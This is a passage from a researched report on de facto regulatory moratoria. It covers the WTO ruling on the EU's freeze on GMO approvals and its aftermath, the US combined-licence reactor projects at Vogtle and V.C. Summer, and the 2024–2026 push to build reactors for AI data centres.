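The EU denied that a moratorium existed, citing missing data and the change in the law. According to the panel's report, it also argued that some applicants had been slow to answer because they were merging or selling their rights. Companies had withdrawn or abandoned 19 of the applications. No company had complained to the European Court of Justice that the EU's institutions were failing to act.

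Because there was no decree to examine, the panel had to infer the moratorium from what governments and the Commission did. It first looked at whether they could stop approvals in the ways the complainants alleged. Governments could object, vote as a blocking minority or withhold their consent, and the Commission could fail to send a draft to the committee or to pass a deadlocked file on to the ministers. The Commission also knew that the five governments had the votes to carry out their declaration of June 1999. The panel then checked whether each application's history was "consistent with" a general freeze.

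The EU objected to the phrase "consistent with" and asked the panel to explain that it might mean only that the facts did not contradict the complainants. It cited a GM potato whose delay could have had another cause. The panel refused. The EU's objection was reasonable for a single application, since a request for more data looks the same whether the official is being careful or stalling. The whole record is harder to explain by caution, because the United States said that before the freeze the EU had completed each procedure under the 1990 directive in less than three years.

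### Why the panel called it undue delay

The complainants wanted a finding that the EU had done more than delay approvals. The case mainly concerned the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on measures that protect food safety and animal and plant health. It requires such measures to be based on a scientific risk assessment. Canada argued that the freeze had turned a requirement to seek approval into a ban on every crop not approved by October 1998, and that the EU had no risk assessment to justify a ban. The EU responded that delaying approvals did not amount to a ban.

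The panel sided with the EU on this point. The moratorium was a procedural decision and did not itself set a level of health protection, so it was not a safety measure under the treaty and did not have to be based on a risk assessment. But the treaty also requires governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay", and the EU had broken that rule.

This made the defeat much milder, because the EU had to reach decisions but could still reject a crop if it had good reasons. In *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, the law professor Sungjoon Cho questions the panel's distinction between the approval law and the freeze. The panel accepted that the law was a safety measure, and the freeze was arguably a way of applying it. By separating the two, the panel avoided the harder question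 of whether science supported the freeze.

Argentina won nothing on the general moratorium. It had claimed undue delay only for individual products and had challenged the moratorium under other provisions, which the panel concluded the EU had not broken.

The national bans fared worse than the freeze. They were safety measures, so they needed risk assessments, and according to the WTO (2006) none had one that met the treaty's definition. The treaty allows a provisional ban when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel ruled out this exception because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the same crops. The EU's lawyers could defend the bans only by casting doubt on the work of its own scientists. The Oakland Institute, an American think tank, stressed that governments could still ban a crop after the ruling if they produced a proper assessment, because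 nobody had challenged the European law that allows such bans.

### What the panel left open

The panel did not decide whether GM products are safe. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the draft report, lists other questions the panel avoided: whether GM crops are "like" conventional ones, whether the EU may require approval before sale, and whether its product-by-product procedure complies with WTO law. The panel also declined to say whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law. It did not apply the Cartagena Protocol, a precautionary treaty from 2000 on trade in living GM organisms, because the complainants were not parties to it.

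The panel was just as cautious about the remedy. In its draft report, it made no recommendation on the general moratorium because the EU had approved two products in 2004. The complainants objected that they would have to start a new case if the moratorium returned. In the final report, the panel recommended that the EU end the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed, without saying whether it did. Nobody appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 21 November 2006, according to the WTO's short case summary, *EC*. The EU said the ruling would make no practical difference.

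The United States disagreed. It told other WTO members that, by February 2008, more than 40 applications were still waiting, one for over ten years, and that more European countries had copied the national bans (WTO 2008). Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks. The US Trade Representative still lists the American case as pending.

### How approvals resumed

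The EU's new labelling and traceability rules applied from April 2004. Food and feed made from a GM crop now needed a label even if they contained no modified DNA, as with highly refined oil. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent were exempt. Each company in the supply chain had to tell the next one in writing that a product was GM and keep the record for five years. A new body, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), took over the scientific assessment.

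In May 2004 the Commission ended the freeze by approving Bt11, an insecticide-producing sweet maize from the Swiss company Syngenta, after ministers had failed to agree on it the month before. The approval covered only imports for food, not cultivation. In July the Commission approved NK603, a Monsanto maize, for animal feed and industrial use, after member states declined to support it in both the committee and the Council.

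The new rules therefore did not produce the majority that had been missing since 1999. Instead, the Commission again used its power to approve a crop when governments were divided. The labelling rules probably made this easier to defend in public, because the five governments had named them as their condition. The American complaint was another reason to act. According to *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*, a news report republished by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale, environmental groups thought the long wait for a verdict had already made the EU more active in approving GM products. The labelling rules and the complaint came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

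### Imports resumed, but cultivation did not

By early 2015 the EU allowed 58 GM products as food or feed, mostly maize, soya, cotton and oilseed rape. That April the Commission approved ten more in one day. Member states almost never gave these approvals a qualified majority. The Commission admitted in a review that year that approval without the governments' support, once the exception, had become the norm for GMOs.

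Since 2004 the Commission has approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a potato called Amflora that the German company BASF developed to produce starch for the paper industry. The EU's General Court annulled the March 2010 approval in December 2013 because the Commission had not resubmitted its amended drafts to the member states. BASF had already stopped selling the potato by then. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, MON 810 maize, which was approved before the freeze.

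Governments probably treated GM imports and GM cultivation differently because Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported soya, and a ban on GM feed would have raised their costs. A government that kept GM seed out of its fields lost little and pleased many voters. In March 2009 the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans on growing MON 810, but 22 of the 27 member states voted to let the bans stand, enough to defeat the proposal outright.

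### Maize 1507

In 2001 the American seed company Pioneer applied in Spain for permission to sell seed of 1507 maize, which resists the corn borer and tolerates a herbicide. EFSA first gave a favourable opinion in 2005. The Commission approved imports of the same maize for feed that year and for food in 2006, but did not put a draft approval for cultivation to the member states' committee until February 2009. The committee reached no majority. The Commission was then required to send the proposal to the ministers without delay, but did not do so.

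Pioneer sued the Commission for failing to act, which no applicant had done during the original freeze. The General Court ruled in its favour in September 2013, and the Commission sent the proposal to the ministers that November. In February 2014, 19 governments opposed the maize. Together they held 210 of the 352 votes then in use, but they needed 260 to reject the proposal. If Germany had voted against it instead of abstaining, they would still have been 21 votes short.

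The rules for this application now required the Commission to approve the maize, but it took no decision. The European Parliament had opposed the approval in January, and many governments asked the Commission to withdraw its proposal. In 2017 the Commission put forward a new draft, and the member states' representatives twice failed to reach a majority for or against. By then a newer procedure allowed the Commission to approve the maize but did not require it to, and it again took no decision. More than twenty years after the application, farmers in the EU still could not legally plant 1507.

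Pioneer's lawsuit took three years and moved its application forward one step. The judges found that the Commission had failed to send a proposal to the ministers, but they did not order it to approve the crop. The moratorium on cultivation effectively continued after 2004 because the Commission would not overrule the governments that objected, even though the law still allowed approval and companies were still applying.

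### The opt-out directive of 2015

In March 2015 the EU adopted a directive that lets a member state keep a GM crop out of its fields without claiming that the crop is dangerous. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude its territory. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban itself for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, but these reasons may not contradict EFSA's assessment of the environmental risks. The directive does not cover imports.

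Until October 2015, governments could use a simplified procedure to exclude their territory from cultivation of MON 810 and of crops whose applications were already pending. Seventeen countries asked to exclude their whole territory, as did Wallonia in Belgium and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. The companies did not contest any of these requests. In those places, the de facto moratorium on cultivation became a formal prohibition.

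The Commission had hoped that governments able to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else. That did not happen in the 2017 votes on maize 1507, even though the draft authorisation would have excluded the countries that had opted out. In October 2015, the European Parliament rejected by a large majority a parallel proposal to let states opt out of GM food and feed.

### Research and trade

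The best evidence on European research comes from a survey that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2003. Of the companies, universities and institutes that replied, 39 per cent had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. Among private companies, the figure was 61 per cent. They mostly blamed the unclear legal situation and uncertain markets. Notifications of new field trials in the EU had fallen by 76 per cent since 1998.

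Companies had an interest in reporting damage, and research projects also end for ordinary reasons. The count of field trials comes from official notifications, so it avoids the companies' reporting bias, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in trials the freeze caused. Supermarkets were removing GM ingredients in the same years, which would have discouraged investment even if approvals had continued.

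The best-known departures came in 2012 and 2013. In January 2012, BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops intended only for the European market. In July 2013, Monsanto said it would withdraw its pending EU cultivation applications, except the renewal for MON 810. Approvals had formally resumed years earlier, so the continuing block on cultivation is a likelier reason for both decisions than the original moratorium.

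American farmers put their lost sales at about $300 million a year, according to Our World Is Not for Sale. That estimate comes from the side that brought the complaint, but even if accurate, it was only about 6 per cent of American maize exports, which were worth around $5 billion a year. The farmers lost most of their maize sales to Europe, although the EU had approved several kinds of GM maize before the freeze. They also grew newer, unapproved varieties, and grain traders mix harvests from many farms, so almost any shipload could contain maize that was illegal in the EU. Soya exports were less exposed because the main GM variety had European approval from 1996.

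### Acreage in Europe and the world

The freeze did not stop GM crops from spreading elsewhere. By the count of ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, farmers worldwide planted 39.9 million hectares of them in 1999 and 67.7 million in 2003, a rise of 70 per cent in the years when the EU approved nothing. In 2019 they planted 190 million hectares. The EU's share that year was about 112,000 hectares of MON 810, nearly all of it in Spain and the rest in Portugal, or

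112,000 / 190,400,000 = 0.06 per cent

Some of the difference in GM planting between Europe and other regions would exist even without the approval delays. Northern Europe has few corn borers, and Europe grows little soya or cotton, two of the crops in which GM varieties spread fastest. But Spanish farmers chose MON 810 maize where corn borers were common, so there was some demand in Europe.

Europe may have had more influence on which crops companies developed. Soya, maize, cotton and oilseed rape make up about 99 per cent of the world's GM acreage, and much of the harvest goes into feed, fibre, oil and fuel. In May 2004, the month the EU approved Bt11, Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat developed for North America. The company cited a shrinking market for spring wheat, but many American and Canadian growers had also opposed the crop because they feared losing buyers in Europe and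 Japan. Argentina was the first country to approve a GM wheat for commercial growing, in 2020. European resistance was only one cause of that delay, since Japanese millers were at least as important to North American exporters.

### The new rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques reopened the question of approvals. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's own DNA at chosen points, often with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Cisgenesis adds genetic material from another plant with which the modified plant could naturally cross. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from new mutagenesis techniques fall under the GMO law, so breeders needed the same approval to make a small edit as to insert a gene from a bacterium.

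The Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), from a forum for legal scholars, calls them the most radical change in European GMO regulation in three decades. They divide the plants as follows:

| Plants | Rules from July 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| Category 1: edited plants whose changes could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding | Officials verify the category; the plant then counts as conventional |
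| Category 2: edited plants with more complex changes | Risk assessment, authorisation, tracing and labelling, as for GMOs |
| Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as MON 810 and maize 1507 | The existing GMO law |

*European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026), from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, gives the same definition of category 1. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide do not qualify, however small the change. The exemption therefore excludes the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success elsewhere.

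Opponents mainly object that shoppers will not be able to recognise category 1 plants. Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe called them "invisible and undetectable" in AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), and said that no labelling or tracing rules would apply to them. He is right about food, but seed must be labelled so that organic farmers can avoid it. Critics also fear that patents will strengthen the largest seed companies. Breeders of category 1 plants will have to list the relevant patents in a public database, and the Commission must publish a study of patents' effects within a year of the regulation entering into force, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026).

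The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. As of December 2026, a breeder who wants to sell an edited plant in the EU therefore still needs a full GMO approval. Before the regulation applies, the Commission must decide what breeders have to submit to prove that a plant belongs in category 1. It collected comments on this until late September 2026.

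## The combined licence, Vogtle and V.C. Summer, 1989–2024

The United States redesigned its reactor approval procedure while no utility was using it. The NRC adopted new licensing rules in 1989, and Congress wrote the central parts into law in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. From 2007 to 2009, utilities applied for licences to build 28 reactors under the new rules, but they finished only two.

### One licence before construction

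The old system had left some of the main decisions until a plant was nearly finished, and the reform moved them to the beginning. A manufacturer can now ask the NRC to certify a standard design, which any utility may use without defending it again at its own hearing. This was a large change for a country that had, according to the Energy Department's *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff* (2024), built more than 50 different commercial designs. A utility can also obtain an early site permit, which settles questions about the location before the utility chooses a reactor. The combined licence then approves construction and operation together, after a public hearing.

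The company still has to show that it has built the plant it promised. The *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) explains that the licence lists inspections and tests, each with a criterion that the plant must meet. The company reports each inspection or test as it is completed, and the NRC reviews every report and inspects a sample of the work. The company may load fuel only after the NRC has found that the plant meets every criterion.

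Opponents can request a second hearing at this stage, but the 1992 Act limits what they can contest. They have to show at the outset that the plant does not or will not meet one of the criteria in its licence, and that the failure would endanger the public. They can no longer argue that the region does not need the power.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added loan guarantees and a tax credit for electricity from new reactors, which at first had to enter service by 2020 to qualify. It also insured the first few projects against delays caused by the NRC or by lawsuits, so Congress evidently still considered licensing a major risk.

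A South Carolina law of 2007 and a Georgia law of 2009 let utilities charge customers for a reactor's financing costs before it opened, which New Hampshire had forbidden at Seabrook. Paying interest as it falls due stops it from compounding. The Georgia Public Service Commission then lowered the approved cost of Georgia Power's share of the Vogtle project from $6.447 billion to $6.113 billion, according to its *Order Adopting Stipulation* (2023). But customers paid years earlier, and would have paid even if the plant had never opened.

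### What became of 28 applications

By 2007 reactors looked attractive again. Gas prices were rising, and utilities expected Congress to limit carbon emissions, according to Holt (2017), in *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina*, a briefing from Congress's research service. The outcomes below come from adding up the entries in the NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* and checking them against its *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*:

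| Outcome | Reactors | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed and built | 2 | Vogtle |
| Licensed, construction abandoned | 2 | V.C. Summer |
| Licensed, never begun, licence still in force | 6 | Turkey Point (2), William States Lee (2), Fermi, North Anna |
| Licensed, never begun, licence terminated | 4 | South Texas (2), Levy (2) |
| Application suspended | 4 | Comanche Peak (2), Shearon Harris (2) |
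| Application withdrawn | 10 | Bellefonte (2), Victoria County (2), Bell Bend, Callaway, Calvert Cliffs, Grand Gulf, Nine Mile Point, River Bend |

The NRC refused none of the 28 units. It licensed 14 and later terminated six of those licences, including the two for V.C. Summer. The remaining eight units are listed in the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*. Only Vogtle 3 and 4 have been built, so a licence did not ensure that a reactor would be completed.

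Vogtle's owners waited almost four years for their licence, and those of Turkey Point in Florida almost nine. But faster licensing would probably not have saved many projects. Gas prices fell sharply after 2008 as fracking increased supply, so even a utility that had received its licence in two years would have faced cheap gas. If it had gone ahead anyway, it would have started building with an even less complete design than Vogtle did.

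Electricity demand stayed flat for a decade, which removed another reason to build, and Congress never passed the expected climate law. Cheap gas probably mattered more than the lack of that law. Kemp and Van Doren calculated for the Cato Institute that a reactor costing $6,700 per kilowatt, far less than Vogtle, would need a carbon tax of at least $175 a tonne to compete with an efficient gas plant. The US government and most experts recommended a tax between $20 and $100 a tonne.

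Both projects that reached construction were in states that still regulate electricity prices. In a competitive market such as Texas, a reactor's owner has to accept the market price, which cheap gas had lowered. In Missouri, which regulates prices, AmerenUE shelved its Callaway reactor in 2009 after legislators failed to lift a ban on charging customers for a plant still under construction. But utilities in Florida and the Carolinas also dropped projects, even though the rules there were more favourable.

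The industry had never expected to build all 28 reactors. While the applications were under review, the American Nuclear Society's magazine reported that officials at the Nuclear Energy Institute thought four to eight might open by about 2018.

By this time the halt in US reactor building no longer met the definition of a de facto moratorium. The NRC was approving reactors, but their owners decided not to build them, mainly because gas was cheaper. Past regulation may still have contributed by making reactors expensive.

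### V.C. Summer

The investor-owned utility South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) held 55 per cent of the V.C. Summer project, and the state-owned Santee Cooper held the rest. In 2008 they expected to spend $9.8 billion and to open the two reactors in 2016 and 2019. Like Vogtle's owners, they chose Westinghouse's AP1000. Factories would make large parts of the plant as modules, and cranes would lower these into place. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 paper projecting three and a half years from the first concrete to commercial operation.

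The NRC issued the licences in March 2012, and workers poured the first concrete a year later. Westinghouse had guaranteed the price, as reactor manufacturers had done in the 1960s, and again the guarantee proved ruinous. The company filed for bankruptcy on 29 March 2017, which allowed it to reject the contracts and leave the owners with most of the overrun. Its Japanese parent, Toshiba, agreed to pay them $2.168 billion.

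On 31 July 2017 the owners of V.C. Summer stopped work on the two new reactors. They had spent about $9 billion, and their latest estimate was that the project would cost $17.9 billion in total before interest and that the second reactor would open in 2025. The reactors would also have missed the deadline for the tax credit, though Congress removed that deadline six months later. SCE&G had considered finishing one reactor, but Santee Cooper was unwilling to continue with either. About 5,100 construction workers lost their jobs.

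The owners had known about serious problems for more than a year. A report by the engineering company Bechtel had told them that the schedule did not reflect the project's actual state and that the detailed design was unfinished. The public learned of the report only in September 2017, when South Carolina's governor released it over the objections of Santee Cooper's lawyers, according to World Nuclear News' *US governor releases report on VC Summer flaws*.

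Federal prosecutors charged four executives over false statements about the project's progress or false records, and all four pleaded guilty. Kevin Marsh, the chief executive of SCE&G's parent company, received two years in prison, and his deputy, Stephen Byrne, received 15 months. The other two had worked for Westinghouse. Dominion Energy, which bought SCE&G's parent in 2019, agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty in a related securities case, according to Nuclear News' *"Summer time" again?* (2025).

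SCE&G's customers had paid about $2 billion towards the reactors by the time work stopped, and they are paying roughly $2.3 billion more over twenty years. South Carolina's 2007 law let a utility recover prudent spending even on a plant it abandoned, whereas Pennsylvania's law had left Duquesne Light's shareholders with the whole loss. Santee Cooper has no shareholders, so its customers have to repay its remaining nuclear debt. (In January 2025 it began looking for a company to finish the reactors.)

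### Vogtle

Vogtle's owners had a budget of about $14 billion and planned to open one reactor in April 2016 and the other in April 2017. The NRC licensed them in February 2012. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the licences because he wanted a binding commitment to the safety changes that followed the 2011 Fukushima disaster, according to ENR's *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia*.

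When Westinghouse went bankrupt, Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, took over the project and brought in Bechtel to manage construction. In January 2018 the state commission approved the company's plan to continue, with new opening dates in November 2021 and November 2022. Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023 and Vogtle 4 in April 2024, each about seven years behind the original schedule.

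The reactors cost their owners about $31 billion, or nearly $35 billion including the money that Toshiba paid. Spangler and colleagues describe the $31 billion as excluding financing, but this is hard to reconcile with their overnight cost of about $11,000 per kilowatt. Two reactors of 1,117 megawatts at that price come to

2,234,000 kW × $11,000 = $24.6 billion

so the remaining $10 billion or so is probably mostly interest.

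In January 2017, two months before the bankruptcy, the Georgia commission had declared $3.5 billion of Georgia Power's spending prudent. It ruled on the rest in December 2023. By then the company's share of the construction cost had reached $10.188 billion after Toshiba's payment, and the company maintained that all of it was prudent. Experts working for the commission's staff blamed management and scheduling decisions for much of the delay, and some would have allowed only about $7.3 billion. The commission unanimously adopted a settlement of $7.562 billion, which left about a quarter of the cost with shareholders. That amount is much closer to the staff's figure than to the company's, although the staff's experts would also have disallowed some financing and fuel costs. In its order, the commission described the settlement as a midpoint between the two sides.

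*Regulators approve deal to pay for Georgia Power's new nuclear reactors* (Amy, 2023) reported that a typical household's bill rose by about 6 per cent, or $8.95 a month. Customers had already paid a monthly surcharge for the project for years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Shareholders lost about $3 billion in total, according to Newsday (2023). Georgia Power survived the long delay partly because customers covered much of the interest, whereas Seabrook's lead owner had gone bankrupt waiting for permission to operate.

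### Unfinished drawings and faulty modules

Both projects began construction before engineers had finished the detailed design. The NRC certifies the features of a reactor that matter for safety, but crews also need drawings that show where each pipe and reinforcing bar goes. At both sites, engineers issued thousands of design changes after the NRC had licensed the reactors, and Bechtel found at V.C. Summer that "the issued design is often not constructible". Utilities had made a similar mistake in the 1960s by starting construction with unfinished designs.

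The modules were meant to speed up construction but often delayed it. At the factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, NRC inspectors found an inadequate quality assurance programme, and workers had to correct faulty parts. Cranes have to lower the modules in a strict order, so one late or defective module can delay all the work that follows.

Both sites also lacked experienced people. The owners had to train engineers and craft workers, and suppliers had to open or convert factories for parts that nobody in the country had made for decades. The pandemic then kept workers away from Vogtle. The staff's experts in Georgia estimated that this delayed the project by four to nine months.

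### What the licence added

Under a combined licence, a builder needs the NRC's approval to change certain parts of the design. By August 2023 the agency had finished reviewing 195 requests to amend the licences for Vogtle. The average request took 223 days, according to *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, the manager responsible for the plant's acceptance tests.

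Some of the amendments had little to do with safety. One licence condition required a test with nitrogen, and the company needed an amendment to use compressed air, which worked just as well. It also needed amendments to edit the bibliography of a document, because the certified design protected the entire text. Small deviations could mean extra work even when they didn't require an amendment. When one batch of paint had a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot instead of the required 100, the company had to submit an analysis to justify using it.

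A slow review could be expensive if it stopped essential work, since six months' interest at 6 per cent on $10 billion already spent is $300 million. But many reviews ran alongside construction, so adding up their durations would overstate the delay. The NRC approved most amendments by the date the company had requested, and the company could ask to proceed with a change at its own risk before the review ended. Inspections were cheap by comparison. Roberts counts 143,000 inspection hours by mid-2022, which at $300 an hour would come to about $43 million, roughly 0.1 per cent of the plant's cost.

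Nist and Lopez-Santiago conclude that the NRC caused no unnecessary delay. This is the agency's judgement of its own work, and it excludes time that the rules made necessary. But Roberts, speaking for the builder, also did not blame the NRC for the plant's long delay and mainly asked for quicker treatment of minor changes. The design was unfinished for reasons other than the licensing system, which made it more expensive to correct. Westinghouse has since applied to renew the AP1000's certification, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

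The NRC also changed its requirements after first certifying the AP1000 in 2006. A 2009 rule required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large airliner, and the agency did not approve the final revision of the design until 2011. The changes came before construction, when they cost least, but they left less time to finish the drawings.

The reform did shorten the wait after construction. The NRC allowed each Vogtle reactor to load fuel about a week after the company reported completing every test. Seabrook had waited almost four years from completion to its full-power licence.

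### Does a long stop destroy the ability to build?

Many people in the industry argue that the United States forgot how to build reactors during its long stop. Vogtle alone cannot prove this, because its builders were inexperienced and the design was new. China offers a useful comparison, since it had been building other reactors continuously when it started its first four AP1000s in 2009 and 2010:

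| Reactors | Planned years from first concrete | Actual years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | 4 | 10–11 |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, Haiyang 1 and 2 (China) | 4.5–5 | 8.6–9.4 |
| Shidao Bay II-1 (China, larger version, begun in 2019) | 4.7 | 5.3 |

China's first AP1000s took almost as long as Vogtle, although they had experienced builders, a different regulator and a version of the design without the American protection against aircraft impact. Most of the delay at Vogtle therefore probably occurred because the AP1000 design was new. Lost skills, American licensing, the bankruptcy and the pandemic together account for perhaps one or two years. The comparison may understate the effect of lost skills, because the Chinese projects had to wait for an American supplier to redesign and retest their coolant pumps.

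The difference in cost was much larger. The two reactors at Sanmen cost about $7.3 billion, roughly a fifth of Vogtle's total cost. Lower Chinese wages explain part of the difference, but inexperienced crews and new suppliers probably made Vogtle more expensive as well as slower.

Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee is a test of how a long gap in construction affects a project when the design is not new. The Tennessee Valley Authority stopped building the reactor in 1985 and resumed in 2007, under the old two-step licensing system. It expected to finish in five years for about $2.5 billion, but took until 2016 and spent $4.7 billion. Resuming construction after 22 years also causes other problems, so lost skills were not the only cause of the overrun.

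Builders can relearn how to build reactors, but doing so is expensive. Vogtle 4 cost about 20 per cent less than Vogtle 3, according to the Energy Department. China's later reactors have reached their construction milestones in about half the time the first four took. Spangler and colleagues project that the next pair of American AP1000s could cost $10,000 per kilowatt and the third pair after Vogtle $6,200, though they call these figures preliminary and academic. The projections assume that utilities keep building without long gaps. When Vogtle 4 opened in April 2024, no other large reactor was under construction in the United States for its workers to move to.

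## Data-centre demand and the push to build reactors again, 2024–2026

When Vogtle 4 opened in April 2024, American utilities had a new reason to want reactors. Technology companies were building AI data centres, which need large amounts of power day and night. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf 2025), a critical report for the AI Now Institute, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise data centres' power demand by 160 per cent by 2030. Since April 2024 the government has sped up licensing and offered loans, and technology companies have signed contracts for thousands of megawatts of nuclear power, but no utility has yet ordered a large reactor.

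### What a long-term contract changes

In a competitive market, cheap gas had held down the price a reactor's owner could charge. A power purchase agreement removes that problem, because the buyer promises to pay an agreed price for many years, often twenty. A reactor of 835 megawatts that runs 90 per cent of the time produces

835 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 6.6 million megawatt-hours

a year, so a price $20 above the market would add about $130 million to its annual income. That can be enough to keep an old plant open or to pay for repairing a closed one.

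The World Nuclear Association's country overview, *United States of America* (October 2026), covers the largest deals. Patel's *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (2026) covers the upgrade deal between Google and Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator.

| Buyer | Seller and plant | Size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Talen, Susquehanna | up to 1,920 MW until 2042 | Plant running |
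| Meta | Vistra, Perry and Davis-Besse | 2,176 MW for 20 years | Plants running |
| Google | Constellation, upgrades to 11 reactors | 890 MW for 20 years | Signed in October 2026 |
| Meta | TerraPower, two reactors | 690 MW by 2032 | First plant of this design under construction in Wyoming |
| Meta | Oklo, a site in Ohio | 1,200 MW by 2035 | 15 MW demonstration unit due in 2028 |
| Google | Kairos Power | up to 500 MW by 2035 | Test reactor under construction in Tennessee |

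The Amazon and Vistra contracts cover about 4,100 megawatts from reactors that already supply the grid, so they mostly change who pays for the power. The Google deal, however, adds capacity by upgrading existing reactors. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4,800 per kilowatt if all the money goes into the upgrades. That is less than half of Vogtle's overnight cost per kilowatt, and upgrading is much less risky than building a new plant.

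The other three contracts depend on designs that no company has yet built at commercial scale. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that small modular reactors, which companies hope to make largely in factories, still face significant barriers to development and construction because they are the first of their kind.

### Three closed reactors

The quickest way to get more nuclear power is to reopen a closed plant. Owners are trying this at three sites, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans, according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). No commercial reactor anywhere is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

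| Reactor | Closed | Size | Technology buyer | Restart planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | 805 MW | None | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | 2019 | 835 MW | Microsoft, 20 years | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | about 610 MW | Google, 25 years | Early 2029 |

Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but had to stop when a fuel assembly tilted over inside the reactor. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor was in cold shutdown (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the plant to its operating temperature and start the chain reaction. Energy Secretary Chris Wright predicted in October that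 it would restart by the end of the year (Arney, *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*, 2026), but the World Nuclear Association expects it to restart in 2027.

Three Mile Island 1, which its owner Constellation has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, is the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted down in 1979. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights to Crane from another of its plants (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact. Constellation has also asked for an exemption and three licence amendments, and says the restart is ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

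All three plants closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive. Their return is therefore good evidence that demand has changed, but weak evidence about regulation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that owners are not spending enough to make the old plants safe, for instance by protecting them against more extreme weather than their designers expected.

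### Faster licensing

President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024 with support from both parties. It lowered the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews and told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with four executive orders. One required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Another set a target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030. The administration also wants to raise nuclear capacity to 400,000 megawatts by 2050, about four times the present level. The World Nuclear Association says almost 300,000 megawatts of that has no identifiable project behind it.

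The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has become much faster at reviewing reactors. In March 2026 it approved a construction permit for TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, its first approval of a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. The Natrium design uses liquid sodium as coolant and produces 345 megawatts, about a third as much as an AP1000. The staff completed the technical review in under 18 months, according to the agency's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026), though two years passed between the application and the permit.

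In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the Tennessee Valley Authority a permit to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). The Commission then issued a third advanced-reactor permit, the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (*NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

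These times are not directly comparable with the four years that Vogtle's owners waited, because Vogtle's combined licence also covered operation, while the new permits cover only construction. TerraPower has to apply separately for an operating licence, as utilities did in the 1970s, so part of the review comes later, when a delay costs more.

TerraPower began construction in April and expects to finish by 2030. PacifiCorp, the utility that backed the project early on, had still not announced a contract to buy the power, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). In September World Nuclear News reported that Bechtel, which was in charge of engineering and construction, was leaving the project.

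The NRC also renewed the AP1000's design certification through 2066 in October. The new version includes changes from nearly 200 licence amendments at Vogtle, so future builders will not need separate approval for them. The renewal does not authorise anyone to build a plant, according to the news report *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026).

### Does speed weaken the safety review?

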